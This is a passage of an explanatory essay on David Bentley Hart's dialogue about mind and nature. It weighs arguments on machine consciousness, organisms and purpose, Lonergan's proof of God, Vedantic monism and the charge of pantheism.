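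So Hermes is wrong to call the novel random. Carman's formula is also wrong, since Shannon's guessers did better as they saw more of the text, partly because they understood it. A reader who knows that Anna fears Vronsky is losing interest in her can rule out many possible next sentences. Shuffling all the novel's letters would make it much harder to compress and leave it meaningless.

Hermes is right that bits do not measure meaning. The shuffled novel carries more bits than the real one, and Shannon set meaning aside when he founded information theory. Carman adds that a model trained on nonsense will find the patterns in it and produce more nonsense. When Alice cries "Curiouser and curiouser!", we recognize a mistake and enjoy it, but a program could print the phrase without recognizing the mistake or enjoying it. Statistical pattern is therefore not by itself meaning. But the compression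 argument doesn't settle whether a system could come to understand something *through* learning such patterns.

Hart calls what language models produce "a mere simulacrum of syntax and semantics". Carman supports him by arguing that a model will write clichés if it sticks to predictable words and may write gibberish if it abandons prediction. But a model predicts each word from the text before it, and a word that is rare in English may be very likely in that context. A model can therefore write an unusual sentence without giving up prediction.

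### Three claims about machines

In The Lamp, Psyche tells the others that machines have never had consciousness or thought and never will, and that none of their functions is "even remotely analogous to the operations of the mind". She makes these claims together, but they need different kinds of evidence.

Psyche argues that no test of performance could settle whether a machine is conscious, since it might do everything a person does and feel nothing. She relies on her earlier argument that nobody can observe experience from outside. But that argument makes it as hard to prove that a machine could never be conscious as to prove that one is.

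In a passage Worrell-Welch quotes (p. 292), Eros says that no machine "ventures out from itself in desire" towards the whole of reality. If thinking requires a conscious longing for truth, an unconscious machine cannot think, however well it reasons, but machines already think if thinking means finding conclusions that follow from premises.

Only the claim about functions can be tested directly by how machines perform, and it now looks false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof-checking program Lean. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Finding such a proof is at least remotely analogous to what a mathematician's mind does.

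Hart did expect machines to become powerful. *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all* (Hart, 2023) argues that computers work so well because they have no unified view of anything and need not judge whether their results are right. In the longer version for Das Goetheanum, he said that computers do not play chess, which is why we cannot win against them, and allowed that AI might one day act so ingeniously that "it might as well be a calculating and thinking agency". So by a mental "function" he probably means an inner act, such as understanding, rather than the result it produces. The new proofs don't refute the claim on that reading, but that reading adds little to what Psyche has already said about consciousness and thought.

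### Is an organism a machine?

Day Five extends the argument from language to life. According to One Cosmos' *Bottom-Up or Top-Down?* (2024), Hart uses the chapter "The Semantics of Life" to attack the idea that abstract physical laws are the primary reality and living organization is secondary. Resistance to compression is no sign of meaning in DNA either, although DNA seems to fit Hermes' argument better than Tolstoy's writing does. DNA's four letters allow two bits each, and even specialized programs cannot compress the human genome much below 1.6 bits per letter, but a random string of the same letters would score two.

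Hephaistos cites the physicist Paul Davies for the view that information is a reduction of randomness. Hermes replies, in Klavan's summary, that if nature has knowledge or information built in, it contains more than physical matter. This conflates knowledge with information. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. Brennan also complains that Hart cites Davies where Davies agrees with him but leaves him out on page 357, where Davies directly contradicts Hart.

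The history of biology gives some support to Hephaistos, who calls an organism "an item of chemical technology". Patheos' *Faith and the Evolutionary Predicament* recounts how vitalists, who held that life contains an irreducible spiritual element, lost the argument in the nineteenth century, when experimenters explained one biological function after another through chemistry.

Psyche and her allies rely on formal and final causes, which can apply even if the chemical explanation has no gaps. An acorn's form makes it the kind of thing that can become an oak but not a horse, and its final cause is the grown oak towards which it develops. On page 329, Hart describes limits on what a thing can become and "a disposition for realizing those limits". A chemist could correctly describe every reaction in the acorn without mentioning that together they build an oak.

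The philosopher Hans Jonas, one of the thinkers Hart draws on, explained in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) how metabolism separates organisms from machines. A car burns petrol without making it part of the engine, whereas an animal turns food into its own body. The animal keeps its form while its matter changes, and it dies if this activity stops. Jonas inferred from this biological fact that even the simplest organism has a stake in its own survival and a trace of inner life, though the inner life is his interpretation.

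Hart also draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who proposed treating biology as the general science and physics as a special case. Rosen defined an organism as a system that produces all the agents that build and repair it, and argued that no computer could fully simulate one. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart disputed that claim in 2009 by constructing a computable model with the circular organization he described.

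### Evolution and purpose

In The Lamp, Hermes calls the neo-Darwinian account of evolution "only a partial, local, restricted truth". In that account, mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, and natural selection preserves the useful ones. For support, Hart turns to biologists who give the organism a more active role.

Barbara McClintock discovered in the 1940s that pieces of maize DNA can move from one place to another. In her 1983 Nobel lecture, she described how cells reorganize their DNA under stress and urged biologists to study "the extent of knowledge the cell has of itself". James Shapiro developed this into a theory of "natural genetic engineering", in which cells cut, copy and rewrite their own DNA. In the physiologist Denis Noble's 1960 model of the heartbeat, proteins in the cell's membrane alter the voltage of the whole cell, which in turn opens and closes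 the proteins. The rhythm comes from this loop, and no single gene contains it. The model is thus a case of a whole governing its parts, though every step is physical.

Noble also sees purpose in the immune system. In Patheos' *Evolution with Purpose*, he describes how immune cells called B cells mutate rapidly when a virus arrives, and the body then uses the antibodies that work best. But the individual mutations aren't aimed at the virus. The cells produce many variants and the body selects among them. This is Darwin's mechanism working within one animal, and the animal's offspring don't inherit the result. The example shows that organisms can use random variation, but not that a mind directs evolution.

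These biologists also do not all share Hart's wider conclusions. The Aquila Report's *How Organisms Reveal Divine Purpose and Design* describes Noble as neutral on religion. Noble and Shapiro co-edited *Evolution "On Purpose"* (2023), a collection on teleonomy. Biologists use that word for goal-directed organization when they want to leave open whether any mind intended the goal.

The standard reply to Hart is that natural selection explains why organisms look purposeful, which extends Millikan's account of hearts and frogs to all of life. First Things' *Evolution and Purpose* reports an objection from the writer Stephen Talbott. He notes that Richard Dawkins and others admit that living things look "as if" they had purposes but never ask how an illusion of purpose would differ from real purpose. Talbott points to a robin that sometimes swallows the worm she has caught and sometimes takes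 it to her chicks. It is hard to deny that the robin has an aim, but a Darwinian can accept this, since selection may explain how creatures with real aims came to exist.

A better objection from Hart's side is that selection can't begin until something copies itself. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman showed that the thing being copied needn't be alive. He put RNA from a virus in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved samples to fresh tubes. After 74 transfers the molecules had lost 83% of their length and multiplied much faster. This supports Hephaistos, who sees no sharp line between chemistry and life. But Spiegelman got his enzyme from infected bacteria, and biologists do not yet agree on how the first copying began without such an enzyme.

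### Does a tree have a mind?

Gubler objects that Hart could be right about form and purpose without every living thing having a mind. A follower of Aristotle could agree that a tree's roots exist to find nutrients and still deny that the tree has a mind, since it doesn't think or write poetry. Yet Hart calls mind "a pervasive reality of organic life, at every level" (page 338). Gubler thinks Hart would answer that mind is a continuous whole which shows itself in different degrees, so any form and purpose in nature is already mental, however faintly.

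This answer assumes that all purpose is mental, which Hart needs to prove to answer Gubler's question. Aristotle himself gave plants a soul, meaning the power to feed, grow and reproduce, but denied that they perceive anything.

Hart's own principles make the problem harder. He writes in Das Goetheanum that real intentionality is impossible without consciousness. If a tree's purposes count as real intentionality, the tree must be aware in some way. Its awareness would help him with the pleonastic fallacy, since evolution would never have had to produce inwardness from nothing. But the evidence for that awareness is the tree's structure and behaviour, and Psyche insists that behaviour gives us no direct access to anyone's inner life. She doesn't accept a computer's intelligent behaviour as any sign of mind.

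Hart can justify treating living beings and machines differently by asking where their purposes come from. He borrows Searle's term "derived intentionality" for the purposes that people give to maps, books and machines. A tree grows and repairs itself, while engineers give a computer its organization. In Aristotle's example, if someone planted a wooden bed and it sprouted, it would produce wood, not another bed.

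This is a real difference between trees and today's computers, but Psyche's claim covers every machine anyone will ever build. Hart discussed one awkward case, xenobots, with the science writer Philip Ball in *A Conversation Between Philip Ball, PhD., and David Bentley Hart*. Xenobots are tiny living bodies that researchers make from frog cells. Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and colleagues introduced them in 2020, using a computer program to design their shapes. Later versions could swim and gather loose cells into new xenobots. Hart can say that the frog cells were already alive. But if engineers ever built something from lifeless parts, and it fed, repaired and renewed itself, it would meet Jonas's test for life, and Psyche would need another reason to deny that it had a mind.

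## How does the argument reach God, and what does it take from Greek and Indian thought?

On Day Six, Psyche turns to the second half of her bargain with Hephaistos, the case for an infinite mind. Hart had already mapped the route in *Mind, Soul, World* (2016), an outline of a planned book on consciousness that he wrote for a colloquium at Notre Dame. Together with Psyche's claims in The Lamp and the passages that reviewers quote from Day Six, it gives an argument in six steps:

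1. Every act of knowing or willing aims at some particular thing and, beyond it, at an unlimited end such as truth or goodness.
2. The search succeeds. The world is open to understanding, and we inquire as if it were open throughout.
3. To exist is therefore to be intelligible, which means able to be understood. Something that nobody could perceive or think about, even in principle, would be no different from nothing.
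4. Whatever is intelligible has the character of an idea, and ideas belong to minds. Being must therefore be, at bottom, an act of understanding.
5. This act has no limits and no parts, since a thing with parts depends on them and cannot be ultimate. It is one infinite, simple mind, in which being and knowing are the same, and Hart calls it God.
6. Finite minds exist and know by participating in this act. Each is a limited share of it, comes from it and tends back towards it.

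### Does an endless search need an infinite goal?

Psyche wanted the rose because she found it beautiful, and she tried to judge truly whether she should pick it. Hart thinks nobody could want or judge anything without a prior interest in beauty or truth as such. The idea goes back to Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue about love set at a drinking party. In it, the priestess Diotima describes a lover who moves from loving one beautiful body to loving all of them, then beautiful laws and sciences, and finally Beauty itself. Hart borrows both this ascent and the party setting. Worrell-Welch notes that each day of the gods' debate ends with a party.

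An old objection to the first step is that even if all acts of will aim at something good, they may not all aim at the same good. Hart can answer, as Plato would, that we call many different things good because of something they share. But perhaps these things only resemble one another, as members of a family do, with no one feature common to them all.

"Unlimited" is also ambiguous. Inquiry has no natural stopping point, because whatever we learn, we can ask a further question. Counting has no stopping point either, but it does not lead to an infinite number. Hart needs an infinite truth towards which all the questions lead, and the absence of a last question does not establish one. He finds support in Karl Rahner, a twentieth-century Jesuit theologian, who held that we implicitly experience the infinite whenever we experience something finite. On this view, we can recognize a thing as limited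 only because our minds already reach past the limit. But to see that a garden has a wall, I need some idea of what lies beyond it, and that could be another garden, which is also finite.

Even if we do aim at an infinite truth, it may not exist, since people have also aimed at perpetual motion and the elixir of life. Hart would reject the comparison because a person can stop looking for the elixir, whereas he thinks we cannot think at all without aiming at truth. Kant came close to agreeing. He held that when we reason, we always look for a further condition behind each one we find and want to complete the series. But he treated this as a rule for inquiry, not as evidence that there is anything at the end. Hart says in the outline that he means truth, goodness and beauty in the older, medieval sense, as realities beyond nature, which states his disagreement with Kant but does not settle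 it.

Hart argues for the older view from scientific practice. In *Where the Consonance Between Science and Religion Lies*, published in Church Life Journal, he writes that the sciences depend entirely on a wager that the world's being and its rational order are the same. But a chemist can work perfectly well by assuming only that the next question is worth asking. The first step correctly describes part of human thought, but it gives us a reason to look for an infinite truth rather than a proof that one exists.

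### From an intelligible world to a mind

For the middle of the argument, Hart turns to Bernard Lonergan, a Canadian Jesuit philosopher who published *Insight* in 1957. Lonergan argued that if everything real is completely intelligible, then God exists, and that everything real is completely intelligible, so God exists. He defends both premises in his notes for a talk, *The General Character of Lonergan's Natural Theology*.

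Lonergan uses "being" to mean whatever we ask about and would know if we answered every question correctly. We answer questions by understanding, so whatever we come to know is intelligible. Anyone who says that part of reality is not intelligible is dismissing a question for no reason, which he calls obscurantism. He then argues that nothing in the world fully explains itself. We explain one event by another, and that one by a third, but even if the chain is endless or circular, we have only replaced one unexplained fact with another. If everything can be understood, there must be something that explains itself and everything else. Lonergan calls this an unrestricted act of understanding, and argues that it has the properties that theologians traditionally attribute to God.

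Brennan complains that Hart, on page 439, gets this argument from chapter XIX largely right but leaves out a "major faith step" that Lonergan takes in chapter X. That chapter is about when a person has enough evidence to stop inquiring and judge that something is so, and Brennan thinks its reasoning would have helped Hart. "Faith step" is an odd phrase for a chapter on evidence, but Lonergan confirms that the proof cannot stand alone. He warns that its 52 pages mostly presuppose the 600 before them, and in one draft he says he is not offering it to just anyone, because it starts from a particular philosophical position.

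Steven Umbrello builds on this warning in *Proof as Sign, Conversion as Condition*, observing that critics usually judge the proof by the premise that the real is completely intelligible. He suggests reading the chapter as an account of what a person must already accept before any proof of God can count as evidence. On that reading, the chapter can do little to persuade Hephaistos, who does not accept those things.

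The most common reading of quantum mechanics also gives a reason to doubt the premise. On that reading, nothing determines that one radioactive atom decays today and its identical neighbour next year, so a physicist who says there is no further answer has grounds in the theory for saying so. Lonergan replies that statistical laws cannot be the ultimate explanation, but this repeats the premise that there must be a deeper one.

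Lonergan also saw the difficulty in moving from Hart's first step to his fifth. According to the archive's description of his typescript, *Insight Chapter 19*, he began a paragraph by asking whether an unrestricted *desire* to understand validly shows even the possibility of an unrestricted *act* of understanding, then crossed it out. In 2016 Hart said he found Lonergan's argument convincing "better than half the time", but Psyche is much surer of the conclusion on the first morning.

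The fourth step, from intelligibility to intelligence, brings in God. In an earlier version, Hart wrote that anyone who believes being is inexhaustibly intelligible must also believe that "reality emanates from an inexhaustible intelligence". The biologist Jerry Coyne quoted this on his website Why Evolution Is True in 2014 and joked that, by this reasoning, even atheist scientists supply evidence for God whenever they discover something. The serious objection behind the joke is that a thing might be intelligible even if no mind ever understood it, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

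Hart replies by asking what an idea is, if not the expression of a mind's intention. Plato considered this view in his *Parmenides* but hesitated to accept it. The young Socrates suggests that the Forms, the patterns that make things what they are, might be thoughts. Parmenides answers that either everything would then think, or there would be thoughts that do not think. Hart comes close to accepting that everything thinks. Aristotle's view that a mind takes on the form of the thing it knows supports him. If one form can exist both in the rose and in Psyche's knowledge of it, then the rose already contains something a mind can hold, though it doesn't follow that a mind put it there.

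The later Platonists, or Neoplatonists, placed the Forms inside a divine Intellect, which is nearer to what Hart needs. But Plotinus, who founded the school in the third century, put the One above Intellect. He reasoned that thinking involves both a thinker and something thought, and that two things cannot be the source of all unity. The One is perfectly simple and does not think in any ordinary sense. Hart wants a God who has both the simplicity of the One and the understanding of Intellect. He can appeal to Aristotle, whose God thinks only of his own thinking, and in 2016 Hart described the end of his argument as "God knowing God".

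Psyche's account of intentionality makes this harder. She argued that to know is to reach towards something one does not yet fully have, but an infinite mind lacks nothing, so it has nothing to reach for. Theologians usually answer that words such as "mind" apply to God only by analogy. That answer is respectable, but it weakens an argument that began with the ordinary experience of choosing a flower.

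### Could nature be mind-like without God?

Many physicalists would reject the argument's second step. The Seen & Unseen reviewer expects them to say that we evolved to see structure that isn't there. That explains physics poorly, because mathematics lets people predict the behaviour of particles our ancestors never needed to know about. A better physicalist reply is that nature really is orderly, and that its order is a basic fact with no further explanation.

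In Wayfare, Gubler describes a position between this and Hart's. The earlier arguments from consciousness and intentionality might convince a reader that nature contains mind-like form and purpose, but not that there is an eternal mental act. Gubler points to Thomas Nagel, an atheist who has considered a similar view. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel argued that the intelligibility of the world is no accident and that natural laws may include a tendency towards life and mind that no one intended. He thus accepts much of Hart's second step but rejects the fourth. Gubler thinks Hart needs a separate, classical argument to get from there to God, which is that the ultimate source of things cannot have parts.

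That argument supports the fifth step, but it does not show that the source is a mind, since a physicalist could propose a source that is simple and mindless. The case against Nagel therefore depends on the fourth step, which is the weakest of the six. Hart could rightly object that a tendency towards mind with no mind behind it is a brute fact, but his own explanation must also stop somewhere. A reader who dislikes brute facts has to decide whether an infinite mind explains itself or only seems to.

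Hart comes close to Nagel when he draws on Friedrich Schelling, a German idealist philosopher. Worrell-Welch reports that on page 438 Hart cites Schelling's saying that nature is visible spirit and spirit is invisible nature. Schelling wrote this in the 1790s to oppose the idea that mind and nature are foreign to each other. He saw nature as a kind of unconscious mind that gradually becomes aware of itself in living things and finally in human beings. This gives Hart a way to join mind and nature without reducing either to mechanism. But a mind that becomes aware of itself gradually is not yet the God of the fifth step, who knows everything eternally.

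Brown therefore has a point when he says that Hart moves too quickly from the failure of physicalism to his own conclusions, which Brown finds "equally insecure". Psyche promised to defeat every alternative, but by the end of Day Six she has not refuted Nagel's. Brown advises Christians to keep their options open, since either physicalism or Hart's monism might prove true.

### "Ātman is Brahman"

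Brown also finds Hart "irritatingly vague" about how God thinks through us, or we through God. This complaint applies to the sixth step, where Hart relies on participation, Plato's word for the way many beautiful things share in one Beauty. Hart uses it to explain how one infinite mind can give rise to many finite ones. That problem is his counterpart to the panpsychists' combination problem, and he answers it mostly with an image. In a speech that Gubler quotes from page 456, all things exist as "one great thought" and our minds are like prisms that catch some of its light. The speaker then corrects this by saying that the prisms are themselves "nothing but crystallizations of that light".

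The correction matters because a glass prism receives light but is made of something else, so the first version keeps God and the soul apart, while in the second there is only light. Indian philosophers have argued over this difference for more than a thousand years, and Hart draws on them directly.

The Upanishads, the Sanskrit texts on which the Vedanta schools comment, teach that *ātman*, the innermost self, is *Brahman*, the ultimate reality. In the best-known passage, a father has his son dissolve salt in water and taste it from every side. The boy cannot see the salt, but it is everywhere in the water. The father then says of the hidden essence of the world, *tat tvam asi*, "you are that". In a line that Christianity Today quotes, Psyche calls "Ātman is Brahman" the most fundamental truth of all real philosophy and religion.

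Shankara, who probably lived in the eighth century, read the saying as strict identity. He held that only Brahman exists and that we take ourselves for separate selves through ignorance, as a person in poor light mistakes a rope for a snake. Ramanuja, in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, defended a unity that preserves difference. He held that souls and the material world are real and depend wholly on Brahman, as a body depends on the soul that animates it. His school is called Vishishtadvaita, often translated as "qualified non-dualism".

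Brown calls Hart's monism "unqualified", which would place him with Shankara, whose school is Advaita. But in 2016 Hart wrote that his readings were "much more vishishtadvaitin than advaitin". He added that, as a Christian, he distrusted Vedanta without enough *bhakti*, or loving devotion. Devotion requires a lover distinct from the beloved. Much of the dialogue fits this view. Eros has a leading part, and the phrase "nuptial union of soul and world" appears on page 459.

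Other passages lean towards identity. One is the silent-witness exercise that RealClearBooks quotes from Kashmiri Shaivism, a tradition outside Vedanta based mainly on scriptures devoted to the god Shiva. Its thinkers held that the world is a real expression of Shiva's consciousness rather than a mistake about it, which suits Hart's view of nature well. But the silent witness Hart finds has no features that would make it one person's rather than another's. Ramanuja would have objected, since he held that consciousness always belongs to a particular self and is always aware of something.

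The book therefore supports Ramanuja on love and the natural world, but sounds more like Shankara or the Shaivas on the mind's inner life. Hart probably intends Ramanuja's position, but he does not say clearly what keeps one finite mind distinct from another, or from God. If a finite mind is a limited share of God's thinking, he also has to explain what happens when it thinks something false.

### Is this Christian?

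The charge of pantheism, the view that God and the world are the same, predates the dialogue. Edward Feser, a Catholic philosopher, made it in his Public Discourse review of *You Are Gods*, and in *Hart's post-Christian pantheism* (2022) he insisted that he meant it as a description, not abuse. In Catholic World Report's *Divine freedom and heresy*, he connected it with Hart's belief that creation follows necessarily from God's nature. Hart thinks that God, unlike Psyche when she picked the rose, does not deliberate about whether to act, because deliberating between options would be a defect in God.

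This belief fits the argument of Day Six. If reality is completely intelligible, there must be a full explanation of why God made this world rather than another, or none. If God could have chosen otherwise for the same reasons, something about the choice remains unexplained, but if he could not, the world had to exist. Lonergan tried to find a middle way, in which God's choice is reasonable but not necessary. Hart accepts the necessity, and the Catholic priest James Dominic Rooney called this heretical. Feser recounts in *Divine freedom and necessity* (2022) that Hart rejected both Rooney's description of his position and the charge of heresy.

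Believing that God creates necessarily doesn't by itself make someone a pantheist. Plotinus thought that the world flows from the One as inevitably as light from the sun, but he did not think the world was the One. Hart likewise holds that everything depends on God and that God depends on nothing. The charge of pantheism is stronger against the passages about crystallized light, where it is hard to say what a creature is apart from God.

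The other worry is that Hart dissolves Christianity into a wisdom common to all religions. VoegelinView's *The End of "Orthodox" Theology in the West* reports that Hart would not have minded "Studies in Vedantic Christianity" as a subtitle for *You Are Gods*. Ehrett, in *Shattering the Stupor of Boredom*, shares the worry as a Protestant, yet praises the end of that book, on the Trinity and on human beings becoming divine, as Hart's most distinctively Christian writing since 2004 or so. Even the dialogue has a biblical echo. In its opening scene, as printed in *The Lamp*, Psyche says that all things "live, move, and exist" in God, which recalls Paul's speech in Acts, where he quotes pagan poets to the philosophers of Athens.

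Williams asks where Jesus is in all this, and Hart gives an answer elsewhere. In Church Life Journal he separates doctrines about Christ and the Trinity, which concern particular events and revealed truths, from a broader theology that asks about the ground of all reality. The dialogue belongs to the second kind, and Hart names Shankara, the Neoplatonist Proclus and the Muslim philosopher Mulla Sadra as its practitioners. Hart had also lectured on Christ and monism at Cambridge in the spring of 2024, a few months before the dialogue came out, and those lectures became *The Light of Tabor*. Williams could still ask whether the God of Day Six would enter history as a particular man, and Psyche's argument gives no reason to expect it.

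### The Coda

After the proof, the gods discuss the effects of the mechanistic view of nature. Hart calls modern disenchantment humankind's "long, ever deepening self-exile" from communion with the rest of creation (quoted in Worrell-Welch). His complaint is about the will as much as about belief. He thinks people who recognize no purposes in nature will recognize no truth except what they can impose, and will see the world as "a great reserve of material resources awaiting exploitation" (quoted in The New Atlantis). Martin Heidegger made a similar criticism of technology in the 1950s. Hart adds that people look for company in their machines because they first stopped listening to living things.

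Brennan, who dislikes most of the book, thinks this may be its best part, though he says it doesn't necessarily follow from the rest. He is right about both. Mechanism could have bad effects and still be true. Hart also doesn't show that belief in a living cosmos restrains people much. Ancient Mediterranean peoples believed gods lived in their woods, and they still cut down a great many trees.

The Seen & Unseen reviewer notes that the problem of evil is largely absent until the Coda. The problem is particularly hard for Hart because if the world is one great thought in the mind of God, and God could not have refrained from thinking it, then plagues and massacres seem to belong to that thought. Christian philosophers have traditionally answered that evil is a lack of something, not a thing in its own right. Lonergan gave this answer, and in a draft passage of *Insight Chapter 19* he called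 the root of moral evil "an irrational", meaning that it contains nothing to understand. This preserves the premise that everything real is intelligible, but it offers little to someone watching a child die. In *The Doors of the Sea* (2005), written after the Indian Ocean tsunami, Hart refused to treat such deaths as part of God's plan and described the world as a damaged version of what God made.

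According to Worrell-Welch, the debate grows gentler at this point. The summary *All Things Are Full Of Gods by David Bentley Hart* quotes Psyche's hope that human beings may yet come to know themselves as "spiritual beings immersed in a world of spirit", but finds the ending downbeat. Hephaistos is still unpersuaded but finds common ground in their love of "the tormented, beautiful world", and the gods rest on the seventh day.
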